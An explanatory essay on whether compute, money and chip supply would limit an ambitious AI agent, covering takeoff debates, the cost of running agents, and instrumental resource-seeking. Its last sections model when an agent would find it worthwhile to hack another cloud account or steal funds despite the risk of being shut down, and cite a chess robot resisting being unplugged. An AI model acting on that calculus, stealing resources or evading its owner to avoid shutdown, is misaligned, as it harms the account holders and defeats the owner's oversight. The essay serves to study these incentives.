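# Whether Limits on Computing, Money and Infrastructure Would Hold Back an AI System with Ambitious Goals

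## What the resource argument says and where it came from

AI systems run on computer chips in data centres, which draw electricity and cost money by the hour. The resource argument is that a system can do only as much as its chips allow, and that somebody else owns the chips, pays the power bill and can switch the machines off. It is a common reply to worries about very capable AI, and it matters most in the debate over takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A takeoff that lasts months or less counts as fast, and it would leave governments and companies very little time to react.

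An agent is an AI model that takes many steps with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to finish a task. Suppose its owner puts $10,000 in an account with a cloud provider (a company that rents out computers) and gives the agent the goal of building a weather-forecasting service that beats the national agencies and finding paying customers for it. A company might spend years on that, but the agent has only what $10,000 buys. At an illustrative price of $2.50 an hour for one high-end chip, that is 4,000 chip-hours, or eight chips running day and night for about three weeks.

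The agent needs ordinary things to keep running. The model's parameters, the billions of numbers that make it up, have to be held in fast memory close to the chips that multiply them. The chips need power and cooling. The agent needs a network connection to reach its tools, its customers or a second machine. It also needs an account in good standing, because the provider can freeze an account over an unpaid bill. The provider usually sets a quota as well, which limits how much of a resource the account may use. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its parameters, the agent could in principle move to another provider. If the developer keeps the parameters private, the model runs on the developer's own servers, and the developer can cut the agent off too.

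Compute is the processing work that chips do for an AI system, and people measure it in operations, chip-hours or dollars. The weather project would use three kinds. Each time the agent reads a page or writes a line of code, it uses inference compute, which is the compute needed to run a finished model. It also needs experimental compute to try out designs for the forecasting model, and training compute for the final run that creates the model. The agent itself came from a far larger training run. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an essay on the state of the industry, puts the cost of developing a leading model in the billions of dollars. The account holds less than a hundred-thousandth of that, so the agent can afford to run for a while but not to train its own successor from scratch.

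### Three versions of the argument

People who make the resource argument often run together three claims that have different premises and would rule out different things.

The *budget version* concerns a single agent, which stops when its money runs out. It assumes that every step costs money, that the account holds a fixed sum, that the agent cannot get money or chips from anywhere else, and that the goal takes more steps than the sum will buy. If all four assumptions hold, the agent must stop before it reaches its goal. The weather agent stops after three weeks, so it could never have carried out a longer plan. The first two assumptions are safe enough, but the last two are doubtful. An agent that sells a modest forecasting product in its second week has found money elsewhere, and some goals that take a company years may take a clever program much less time. Even where the budget version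 holds, it rules out only long projects by agents that nobody wants to fund, so it doesn't apply to a system whose developer is willing to pay for it.

The *supply version* of the argument applies to the whole planet rather than to one account. The world has a finite stock of AI chips and a finite amount of power to run them, and both grow slowly compared with how fast software can copy itself. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, bringing new chip technology into the factories and producing a stock of chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years. If a given amount of AI work also always takes about the same amount of hardware, the total amount of AI work in the world cannot jump. That would rule out an AI population that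 grows a thousandfold in a week, however rich its backers.

The weak premise is that each unit of work requires a constant amount of hardware. If the stock of chips doubles in a year while better programs get ten times as much work out of each chip, the stock does twenty times the work. The supply version of the argument also doesn't address who controls the chips. One company, or one system, could gain control of a large share of the existing stock even if nobody made any new chips.

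According to the *experiment version* of the argument, even if software can improve quickly, self-improvement stalls without more chips, because researchers find better methods largely by running experiments, which take compute. If a million automated researchers shared the chips that used to serve a thousand human ones, each would have a thousandth of the compute that a human had, and most would be waiting to run their experiments. This would stop progress only if small tests were a poor guide to what happens at full scale and hard thinking were a poor substitute for running the test. Economists express the second condition as an elasticity of substitution, which measures how well one input can replace another. When it is below 1, the scarcer input becomes a bottleneck.

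If those premises are true, they rule out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating through better software alone while the number of chips stays fixed. They still allow a takeoff over several years in which the number of chips also grows.

Evidence for one version of the argument is often not evidence for another. An agent that stops when its $10,000 runs out illustrates the budget version, but it doesn't show whether chips would hold back a laboratory with $100 billion to spend. The versions about supply and experiments are the ones that matter for takeoff speed. *Foom and Doom 1*, an essay that expects a very abrupt takeoff, argues that anyone who expects a smooth one has to name a bottleneck that is itself slow to remove. Chips are an obvious candidate. *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry from the web forum LessWrong, lists a learning algorithm "too demanding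 for the hardware" among the possible causes of a takeoff that lasts years or decades.

### From Good to Davidson

The resource argument is a reply to an idea that goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Intellect is the only input in that passage. Sixty years later, Forethought quoted it as a starting point and then had to add chips, factories and waiting times.

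Hardware became a subject of open dispute in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about takeoff on the blog Overcoming Bias. They debated live in June 2011, and Yudkowsky's institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the exchange in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. ("Foom" is slang for an extremely rapid takeoff.) Hanson expected something like the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes this as many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries, with each improvement giving the next inventor a place to start. Hanson also doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world.

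Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) argued that self-improvement compounds. A researcher of fixed ability adds improvements at a steady rate, so progress *y* after time *t* is *mt*. A system that applies its improvements to its own ability follows d*y*/d*t* = *my*, so its progress grows exponentially, as e^(*mt*). Yudkowsky thought a real system of this kind would either stall or improve very rapidly, because gradual improvement at human speed would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. A commenter rightly objected that *m* can take any value, so the equation determines the shape of the curve but not its speed. Yudkowsky himself did not believe that anyone could predict the course of a takeoff in numbers.

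In the same post, Yudkowsky treated hardware mainly as something a system could acquire. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors whose planned self-improvements would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet or, more legally, finds a service with almost unlimited demand, rents a huge amount of computing power and needs only half of it to cover the cost. This argues directly against the budget version. Yudkowsky guessed that 10,000 times the compute might speed up self-improvement only tenfold. At that rate, the fifty years would become five, which is not a fast takeoff. The rest of the case depends on compounding, because each later improvement also runs on 10,000 times as much hardware and so contributes more to the next one. Yudkowsky granted that finite hardware sets a ceiling, but placed it very far above the human brain. A reader replied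 with an early form of the supply version, arguing that an AI would depend on the human economy for a time because humans would have to build its parts.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the dispute its standard vocabulary in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter on takeoff, sets out the central equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

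Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Past a point that Bostrom called the crossover, most of the effort comes from the system itself, so optimisation power rises with intelligence. If recalcitrance then stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two increases cancel out and growth is linear. In these terms, the resource argument is that recalcitrance climbs steeply once a project has bought all the chips it can get. Bostrom leaned the other way and counted hardware among the potentially easy routes, because a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more of it. He concluded in the chapter that a takeoff of minutes to days, or of months to years, was more likely than one of decades, though he did not exclude the slow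 case. The guide's author was not persuaded by this conclusion.

Part of Bostrom's case was the hardware overhang, a stock of spare chips that a better program could use at once. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, describe how one could build up if chips keep getting cheaper while the right algorithms remain very hard to find. When somebody finds them, plenty of cheap computing power is available, and copies of the new AI can spread across it until they outnumber people. In that case the supply version of the argument fails, because the chips already exist.

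The reading group raised an obvious objection. If hardware is cheap and useful, one member asked, why would a project close to human-level AI not have bought plenty of it already? Another said overhangs were one-off events that developers had probably used up. The doubters have mostly been right. Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, according to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and factories could easily switch to AI designs. That was an overhang of a sort, in manufacturing capacity. AI companies have drawn on it ever since, and the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. Few of those chips sit idle. But an overhang does not require idle chips. If someone found a much more efficient algorithm tomorrow, the owners of busy data centres could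 run it on this much larger capacity without buying new machines.

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, included hardware in its model of AI progress. In the model, an AI's capability depends on "effective compute", which is the physical compute used in training multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. More capable AI automates more tasks, which attracts investment and speeds up work on both chips and algorithms, raising effective compute further. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a plain-language account, starts with a coding assistant that does perhaps 1 percent of the work of building the next AI and discusses what happens as that share rises towards 100 percent.

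Davidson's median estimate for takeoff was 2.9 years, with an 80 percent interval from 0.8 to 12.5. This covers the period from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them. Bostrom's minutes and days refer to a later period, which starts roughly where Davidson's ends. Davidson guessed that this later period would take less than a year. So Davidson built a model around chips and took their scarcity seriously, but still expected the final stage to be fast or close to it.

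### The dispute in 2026

In May 2026 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, said he expected the compute needs of advanced AI to slow takeoff. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, replied that far more efficient designs are possible.

Both could be right. Soares's point is about what a good design would need to run, and the usual evidence for it is how little energy the human brain uses. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* had earlier disputed even this, arguing from limits on efficiency against a takeoff of days or hours. Even if such designs exist, somebody or some system still has to find one, and the search itself takes compute. If it takes thousands of large experiments, the supply of chips would slow the takeoff even though the finished design would need very few. If a capable system could work out the design from existing results, the data centres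 of 2026 would become an enormous compute overhang almost overnight. The main question is therefore how much compute the search would take. The brain is poor evidence about that, because the evolutionary search that produced it is hard to convert into chip-hours.

By the autumn both sides had measurements to argue over. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, a November 2026 survey of the debate, quotes the independent evaluator METR on progress inside the AI company Anthropic. METR determined that the speed-up of late 2025 did not come from faster growth in training compute, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. This counts against the view that progress can only go as fast as the chips arrive, but METR worked from company data that outsiders cannot check, and a finding about training compute does not settle how much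 experimental compute contributed. The futurist Ramez Naam reached the opposite conclusion in September, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*. Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, and argued that diminishing returns make each further acceleration take exponentially more compute and money. Naam added that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that this forecast might do the same.

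## How much work a computing budget buys

The weather-forecasting agent in the opening example had $10,000 to spend. One line of arithmetic turns that sum into an amount of work:

tasks = (dollars ÷ price of a chip-hour) × tokens per chip-hour ÷ tokens per task

A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes text, usually a word or part of one. The last three quantities vary widely with the chip, the model and the job, so the same $10,000 can pay for a few hundred tasks or many thousands.

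### A worked example

The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a study from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, puts Kimi K3 in the same size range as Anthropic's closed Mythos and Fable 5 models. Its running cost is therefore a reasonable stand-in for the cost of running a leading model.

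The first step is to buy chip-hours. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that the B300, one of Nvidia's high-end chips, rented for $10.85 an hour on 28 November. At that price, $10,000 buys about 920 chip-hours, or just under five days on a machine with eight chips. The opening example assumed $2.50 an hour, which is closer to the price of the older H100. Customers were paying $2.74 an hour for that chip in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Although the H100 rents for less, Quilici and colleagues got 12 times as much work per dollar from the B300 on Qwen3.5, another open model.

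The second step converts chip-hours into tokens. SemiAnalysis runs a benchmark, also called AgentX, that replays recorded coding-agent sessions on different machines. Morph's *InferenceX, explained*, a vendor's guide to the results, lists 4,051 tokens per second per chip for K3 on B300s when each agent receives 100 tokens a second. That is 14.6 million tokens per chip-hour, or 13.4 billion for the whole budget.

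Tokens per task is the easiest step to get wrong. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, found that K3 writes 120,000 tokens over 83 turns on an average task in AA-Briefcase, its test of office work. A turn is one call to the model, and at each turn the agent sends the model the whole history of the task again. The throughput figure counts this repeated text, so tokens per task must include it too. vLLM (2026), a project that makes free software for running models, reports that the median call in the AgentX recordings has 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. If office work needs about as much context as the coding in those recordings, 83 turns come to roughly 12 million tokens, about a hundred times what K3 writes.

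Dividing 13.4 billion by 12 million gives about 1,100 tasks, at $9 each. That figure depends most on the assumption about context, and halving the assumed context would nearly halve the cost. Two other methods give lower but broadly similar costs. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens, $15 per million output tokens and a tenth of the input price for text that it has already processed, so the same task would cost about $6.60 through its own service. The other method counts agents instead of tokens. vLLM ran 48 K3 agents at once, at a somewhat slower speed, on 16 GB300s, which are closely related to the B300. If those chips also rented for $10.85 an hour each, an agent would cost $3.60 an hour, and an average Briefcase task, which takes K3 56 minutes, would cost about $3.40.

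At an illustrative wage of $60 an hour, the $9 cost of one attempt would pay for nine minutes of a professional's time. The agent is therefore cheaper on any task that would take the professional more than nine minutes, as long as the result is usable. If only one attempt in four is usable, each good result costs $36, plus the time someone spends picking it out. The whole $10,000 would pay for about a month of the professional's work, or for 1,100 attempts by the agent, which take less than a week.

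Owning chips costs far less per hour than renting them. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* puts the cost of owning a B300 at $2.26 an hour for a large cloud company, about a fifth of the November rent. At that cost, the $9 task comes to less than $2. Rents also rose steeply in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported that they had risen since January by 120 percent for the B200, the B300's predecessor, and by 160 percent for the older H200. The cloud company Nebius raised its B300 price from $7.85 to $9.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. An agent with a fixed sum can therefore rent fewer chip-hours when demand rises.

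### Memory, speed and long tasks

The whole model has to fit in the memory of the machine that runs it, so an agent can't buy chip-hours in arbitrarily small amounts, as the arithmetic so far has assumed it can. K3's files take up about 1,560 gigabytes, slightly more than the 1,536 gigabytes of fast memory in a machine with eight B200s. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, by Umans, a company that sells access to the model, lists the smallest workable options as two of those machines or one machine with eight B300s, which has 2,304 gigabytes. At the November price, the B300 machine costs $87 an hour, or about $2,100 a day, which is roughly the least anyone could pay to rent a private copy of K3, even to run a single agent.

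The minimum is this high because models like this use different parameters for different tokens, so all of the parameters have to be in memory. K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October, also has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion of them for any one token, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report from a Chinese technology news site. Compressing the model from 16 bits per parameter to 4 cuts the memory it needs from 5.6 terabytes to about 1.4. A smaller model needs even less. DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, which Willison (2026) singled out as perhaps the best value available in the summer, has 304 billion parameters in 167 gigabytes, so it fits on one B300, at $11 an hour.

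This minimum doesn't apply to a customer who buys tokens from a provider, because many customers share the machine. Five dollars is enough to ask K3 a few questions. The minimum matters to an agent that needs a copy that it controls and that no provider can switch off.

The buyer also has to choose between more copies and faster ones. To produce a token, the chips must read the relevant parameters from memory. If fifty agents are waiting for their next token, much of that reading can serve all of them at once, so a chip serving many agents does more work in total. But each step takes longer, because the chip also has to go through every agent's history. The table compares the DeepSeek V4 Pro results with those in SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72*. The cost column applies the November B300 rent to the DeepSeek figures.

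| Tokens per second for each agent | DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300: total tokens per second per chip | Cost per million tokens at $10.85 an hour | Kimi K3 on GB200: total tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 87,616 | $0.03 | 6,234 |
| 50 | 71,955 | $0.04 | 4,579 |
| 75 | 11,247 | $0.27 | 3,152 |
| 100 | 8,337 | $0.36 | 2,273 |
| 150 | 7,588 | $0.40 | 1,247 |
| 200 | 4,418 | $0.68 | no result |

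Speeding up a DeepSeek agent fourfold, from 50 to 200 tokens a second, cuts the chip's total output to a sixteenth. Some of that loss may come from unfinished engineering, since output drops steeply between 50 and 75 tokens a second, where the best-performing serving software also changes. K3's output falls more evenly, to about a fifth when speed rises fivefold.

The better choice depends on the job. An agent that has to check ten thousand documents can divide them among slow, cheap copies. vLLM, for example, ran 256 DeepSeek agents at once on 12 chips. A long proof in which every step depends on the one before gains little from extra copies, so the budget has to pay for speed at a much worse rate. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) notes that people already pay premium prices for "fast modes". Even the slowest speed in the table, 30 tokens a second, is quick by human standards,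 since a model running at that speed writes a page in under half a minute.

Harder tasks use up a budget faster than their length suggests. Suppose each turn adds *d* tokens to the history and the task takes *n* turns. The model processes *d* tokens on the first turn, 2*d* on the second and so on, which adds up to

*d* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

With 2,000 new tokens per turn, a task of 40 turns takes 1.6 million tokens and a task of 80 turns takes 6.5 million, so doubling the turns almost quadruples the tokens. Providers reduce the cost by storing the results of earlier processing. In the AgentX recordings, more than 96 percent of the input could be reused this way, and Moonshot charges a tenth of its normal price for such input. Even so, re-reading old text accounts for about half of the $6.60 bill. Token use grows more slowly once the history reaches the model's limit, about a million tokens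 for K3, because the agent then has to shorten its history to continue.

Attempts at hard tasks also fail more often. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, one success takes 1/*p* attempts on average. If an agent solves a problem one time in a hundred, a solution costs on average a hundred times as much as a single attempt, and each attempt is probably long.

### What notable results have cost

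The piece of AI research with the best-documented price is an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes let a computer check that a message or website is authentic. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), an international team that included Leiden researchers designed HAWK to resist future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's Mythos Preview model had found a much better attack. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges for using its models.

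HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attack would be possible if someone could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice. Nobody knew whether HAWK's lattice had a symmetry that could be found this way. Several copies of Mythos worked on the problem, with access to published papers and mathematical software. One copy considered the key idea and dismissed it as infeasible. A second kept working on it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed that it worked. Mythos then wrote a program to carry out the full attack.

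For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected computation needed to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended. One Anthropic researcher, who knew theoretical computer science but did not specialize in lattices, supervised the work and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas.

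At $60 an hour, $100,000 would pay one professional for about ten months. Specialists had looked at HAWK for two years without finding this attack, so the price looks low. It is less clear how far the example applies to other research. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics and extended tools that experts already knew. A larger budget should help most with trying many combinations of known tools, but spending $100,000 could produce nothing in a field that still lacks the right ones.

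Running the chips for the HAWK attack probably cost much less than $100,000. vLLM calculated that buying tokens at Anthropic's price for another model, Opus 5, costs 14.6 times as much as processing the same number with K3 on one's own chips. If the same ratio held for Mythos, the computing for the attack cost the chips' owner about $7,000. This is only a guess, since the three models differ, but it suggests that a developer could get much more computing than a customer for the same money.

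Anthropic published a second result, which cost about the same, on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. This version scrambles the data seven times instead of ten. Mythos found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. The attack has no practical use, because the attacker would first have to obtain the encryptions of 2^105 messages of their own choosing. The run produced a billion output tokens at a total cost of about $100 per million.

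The amount of work a budget buys evidently depends on what the system expects to be possible. The early AES runs wasted money because Mythos concluded that nobody could improve on existing attacks on such a well-studied cipher, and it stopped looking. A researcher then pointed out that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and don't try. Mythos rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas, and a few more short messages kept it from drifting to easier targets.

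Mythos took about a week to find the AES attack, but two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was right. At $60 an hour, their several hundred hours would add perhaps $20,000 or $30,000 to the bill. The HAWK attack was easier to check because anyone can run it on a test key and see whether it works.

Both figures cover only successful searches. Including the searches that found nothing would raise the average cost of a discovery. Routine work is far cheaper. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put the average cost of a task in its general test of ability at $1.80 for Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's leading models at the time, $0.94 for K3 and $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The HAWK attack cost as much as 55,000 such tasks at the Opus price.

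### Falling prices and the rising cost of the best models

The weather agent's $10,000 is a tenth of what the HAWK attack cost, but the price of a given level of ability falls quickly. In the summer of 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as leading closed models four to seven months older, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In July, GLM-5.2 cost $0.32 per task on the Artificial Analysis test. If the older closed models cost about as much as Opus 4.8, the price of their level of ability fell 6-fold to 45-fold in about half a year. Part of such a fall is a one-time effect of sellers accepting thinner margins.

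Better software and better chips both increase the work a computing budget buys. SemiAnalysis reported a hundredfold improvement in the performance of DeepSeek V4 in the 26 days after its release. That jump reflects how badly new models run at first more than the improvement to expect every year. The B300's twelvefold advantage over the H100 came with about three years of chip development, which works out at 2.3-fold a year. Developers also learn to get the same ability from less training, so a smaller, cheaper model can do the job. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that the training compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 10 each year.

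That range applies to training, and the price of using a model may not follow it exactly, but it gives a sense of scale. If the price of a fixed piece of work falls by a factor of *r* each year, a job that costs *C* today will cost *C*/*r*^*t* after *t* years. After two years, a search on the scale of the HAWK attack would cost about $11,000 if prices fell threefold a year, slightly more than the $10,000 account holds, and about $1,000 if they fell tenfold. Rising chip rents offset some of this fall. If rents doubled over the two years, the search would cost about $22,000 in the threefold case.

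The argument that a limited budget would hold back an AI system weakens over time if the system's goal stays the same. A sum too small to pay for a piece of work in 2026 may well be enough in 2028, even if the system has not earned or stolen any money.

The best available performance has become more expensive, however. Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for K3's predecessor, K2.6, and charges $15 for K3. On the Briefcase tasks, K2.6 wrote 42,000 tokens on average and K3 wrote 120,000, so the cost of the output alone rose from 17 cents per task to $1.80. On the general test, K3 used 21 percent fewer output tokens than K2.6 and scored higher. It uses the extra tokens on long office tasks, where more work can produce a better result.

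Cheaper computing can therefore make up for a small budget more easily when the goal doesn't require beating competitors. An attacker can wait for prices to fall because a cipher doesn't get stronger in the meantime, although someone richer may break it first. The weather agent, however, has to beat the national agencies. If they adopt the same cheaper models, the agent's forecasts may still not be the best, even though its $10,000 will buy much more forecasting in 2028.

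## How a limited budget changes what a goal-directed system does

A small budget reduces how much work an agent can do and also changes which actions are worth taking. Suppose the weather agent could spend $500 on rewriting its code to make everything it does afterwards cost 20 percent less. If it has $10,000, the remaining $9,500 buys as much work as $11,875 would have bought without the rewrite, so the rewrite is a good investment. If it has only $2,000, the remaining $1,500 buys as much as $1,875 would have, so the agent should keep the slow code.

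An agent with too little money for its goal also has a reason to get more. Money and compute help with so many different goals that an agent may seek them even if nobody asked it to. Acquiring them is an instrumental goal, one an agent pursues for the sake of something else. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to acquire resources for this reason. He called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will appear unless something explicitly counteracts them.

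In *AGI-08 Talk*, a conference talk transcript, Omohundro (2009) illustrated the argument with a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It wins more with more computing power and none if somebody unplugs it, so it has a reason to acquire computers and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off. Nothing in its goal counts against stealing computers. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) added that a system gains by acquiring resources early, because it can use them for longer and keep others from getting them first. An agent may therefore look for more money well before it runs short.

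The argument applies only to a system that can consider such actions. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University blog, objects that a program's goal has meaning only within the search space that its programmers defined. A chess program that chooses among legal moves can't choose to steal a processor, even if it would play better with one. The objection is sound for programs of this kind, but an agent with a command line, a payment card and an internet connection can choose from a much wider range of actions, including buying or stealing compute.

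### What an ideal agent would take

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model. Their universe consists of *n* regions, each of which is in some state. At every step the agent chooses an action in each region, and the action determines the region's next state. The agent also has a pool of resources, which can include energy, machines and technical knowledge. It divides the pool among the regions, and what it assigns to a region determines which actions it can take there. Some actions use up resources and others produce new ones. The agent cares only about how things stand at the end, and the value of the whole is the sum of the values of the regions:

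*U*(*s*) = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ)

The agent always carries out a plan that gives the highest possible total.

Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, so that every state of that region has the same value. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that the agent may still take resources from the region if it can start what they call a "cheap lunch" there. This is a series of actions in the region that gives back everything it uses and at some point yields something extra. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually return more energy than it took to make them. If the agent's best plan leaves enough spare resources to start a cheap lunch in the region, then at least one equally good plan takes resources from there.

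A second theorem is stronger. Let *u* be the best result the agent can achieve in the other regions without any help from this one. If a cheap lunch here would supply what the agent needs for a result better than *u*, then every optimal plan takes resources from the region. The third theorem extends this to an agent that does care about the region. Let Δ*u* be the difference in value between the region's best and worst states. Every optimal plan still takes resources from the region if

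value achievable elsewhere with the region's resources > *u* + Δ*u*

The agent's concern for a region therefore protects it only if that concern outweighs the gain elsewhere.

An agent may change a region even if it cares strongly about what happens there. In a toy example called the Bit Universe, each region is a string of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It values 1s, but more in some regions than in others. If it places no value on the 1s in a region, and there are enough 0s elsewhere to use the energy on, every optimal plan burns all of the region's bits or all but one. If it does value them, it burns the region's 0s or turns them into 1s, leaving at most one 0. Either way, anyone who lived in the region and liked the original pattern would lose it.

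Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to argue that plentiful resources in space would not by themselves lead a powerful AI to ignore the Earth. The AI would still take the Earth's resources as well if doing so brought a net gain. They estimate that an average square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds roughly 100 million joules in plants and other living matter.

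The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, includes this work among recent attempts to state formally that artificial agents are likely to seek power. The proofs are short, and their conclusions depend heavily on the assumptions. The most important one, made in the second theorem, is that extra resources would make a better result possible. The theorem therefore can't show how many goals this is true of. If the weather agent could do everything it wanted with $6,000, the theorem would not imply that it had any reason to seek more than its $10,000.

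The model also leaves out risk and delay. The agent knows exactly what each action will do, so its plans for gaining resources never fail. Because only the final state counts, it loses nothing by spending a century building solar panels first. The agent also isn't part of the universe it acts on, which makes it awkward to represent somebody switching it off. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge this, and say the model can't show when an agent with limited ability would start to behave this way. These omissions matter a great deal for an agent on a small budget, because its owner can shut it down if it tries to take more resources.

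### When the risk is worth it

Whether the weather agent should take that risk depends on the marginal value of its budget, which is how much one more dollar would add to its chance of success. In a 2013 post, Omohundro applies the same idea inside a system, where a rational system moves resources between its parts until a little more would help each part equally. An agent can similarly compare the money it has with the money it might get.

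Suppose the agent works by making independent attempts that cost $10 each and succeed one time in a thousand. One success then costs $10,000 on average. If *b* stands for this average cost and *B* for the budget, the chance of at least one success is very nearly

*P*(*B*) = 1 − exp(−*B*/*b*)

The first $10,000 gives the agent a 63 percent chance of success. The second adds 23 percentage points and the third only 9, so the value of extra money falls quickly as the budget grows.

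Before it starts work, the agent has an opportunity to double its budget, perhaps by breaking into somebody else's cloud account. With probability *q* its owner notices and shuts it down, and it achieves nothing. The attempt pays if

(1 − *q*) × *P*(2*B*) > *P*(*B*)

Because *P*(2*B*) equals *P*(*B*) × (1 + exp(−*B*/*b*)), the condition simplifies to

*q* < 1 / (1 + exp(*B*/*b*))

| Budget | Chance of success now | Chance after doubling | The attempt pays if *q* is below |
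|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (0.1*b*) | 10% | 18% | 0.48 |
| $10,000 (*b*) | 63% | 86% | 0.27 |
| $30,000 (3*b*) | 95% | 99.8% | 0.05 |
| $50,000 (5*b*) | 99.3% | 99.995% | 0.007 |

An agent should accept a one-in-five risk of shutdown if it has $10,000 but refuse it if it has $30,000, even though its goal and its respect for the law are the same in both cases.

If the agent's goal is instead to produce as many forecasts as possible, and their value rises in proportion to its resources, doubling the budget doubles the value, however much the agent already has. The attempt is therefore worth making whenever *q* is below 0.5, and worth repeating after each success. If *q* is 0.4, the agent should keep going even though it has only a 0.6 percent chance of surviving ten attempts. If it survived, it would have 1,024 times its original budget, so the average result is about six times that budget.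 An agent with the limited goal, starting with $10,000 and facing a 10 percent risk each time, should double its budget twice, to $40,000, and then stop.

A tight budget can make much larger risks worthwhile. Suppose an agent has spent $9,000 without success and could steal $10,000. Its last $1,000 gives it a 10 percent chance of success, while $11,000 would give it 67 percent, so stealing improves its odds if the risk of being caught and stopped is below 86 percent. If an agent has $10,000 and its goal requires a single training run that costs $15,000, it can't succeed within its budget, so it loses nothing by gambling. A hard spending limit caps the damage an agent can do with its own money, but the agent has the strongest reason to get around the limit just before the money runs out.

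The owner can weaken that incentive by offering a legitimate way to get more money. Suppose an agent with $10,000 can ask for another $10,000 and expects the owner to agree half the time. If a refusal leaves it with its original budget, the largest risk worth taking falls from 27 percent to 13 percent, because asking secures half the expected gain. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, proposed something similar in case nobody can build a robustly safe AI. People could give such systems demands that take few resources to satisfy, and credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what a system gets by cooperating and by successful aggression.

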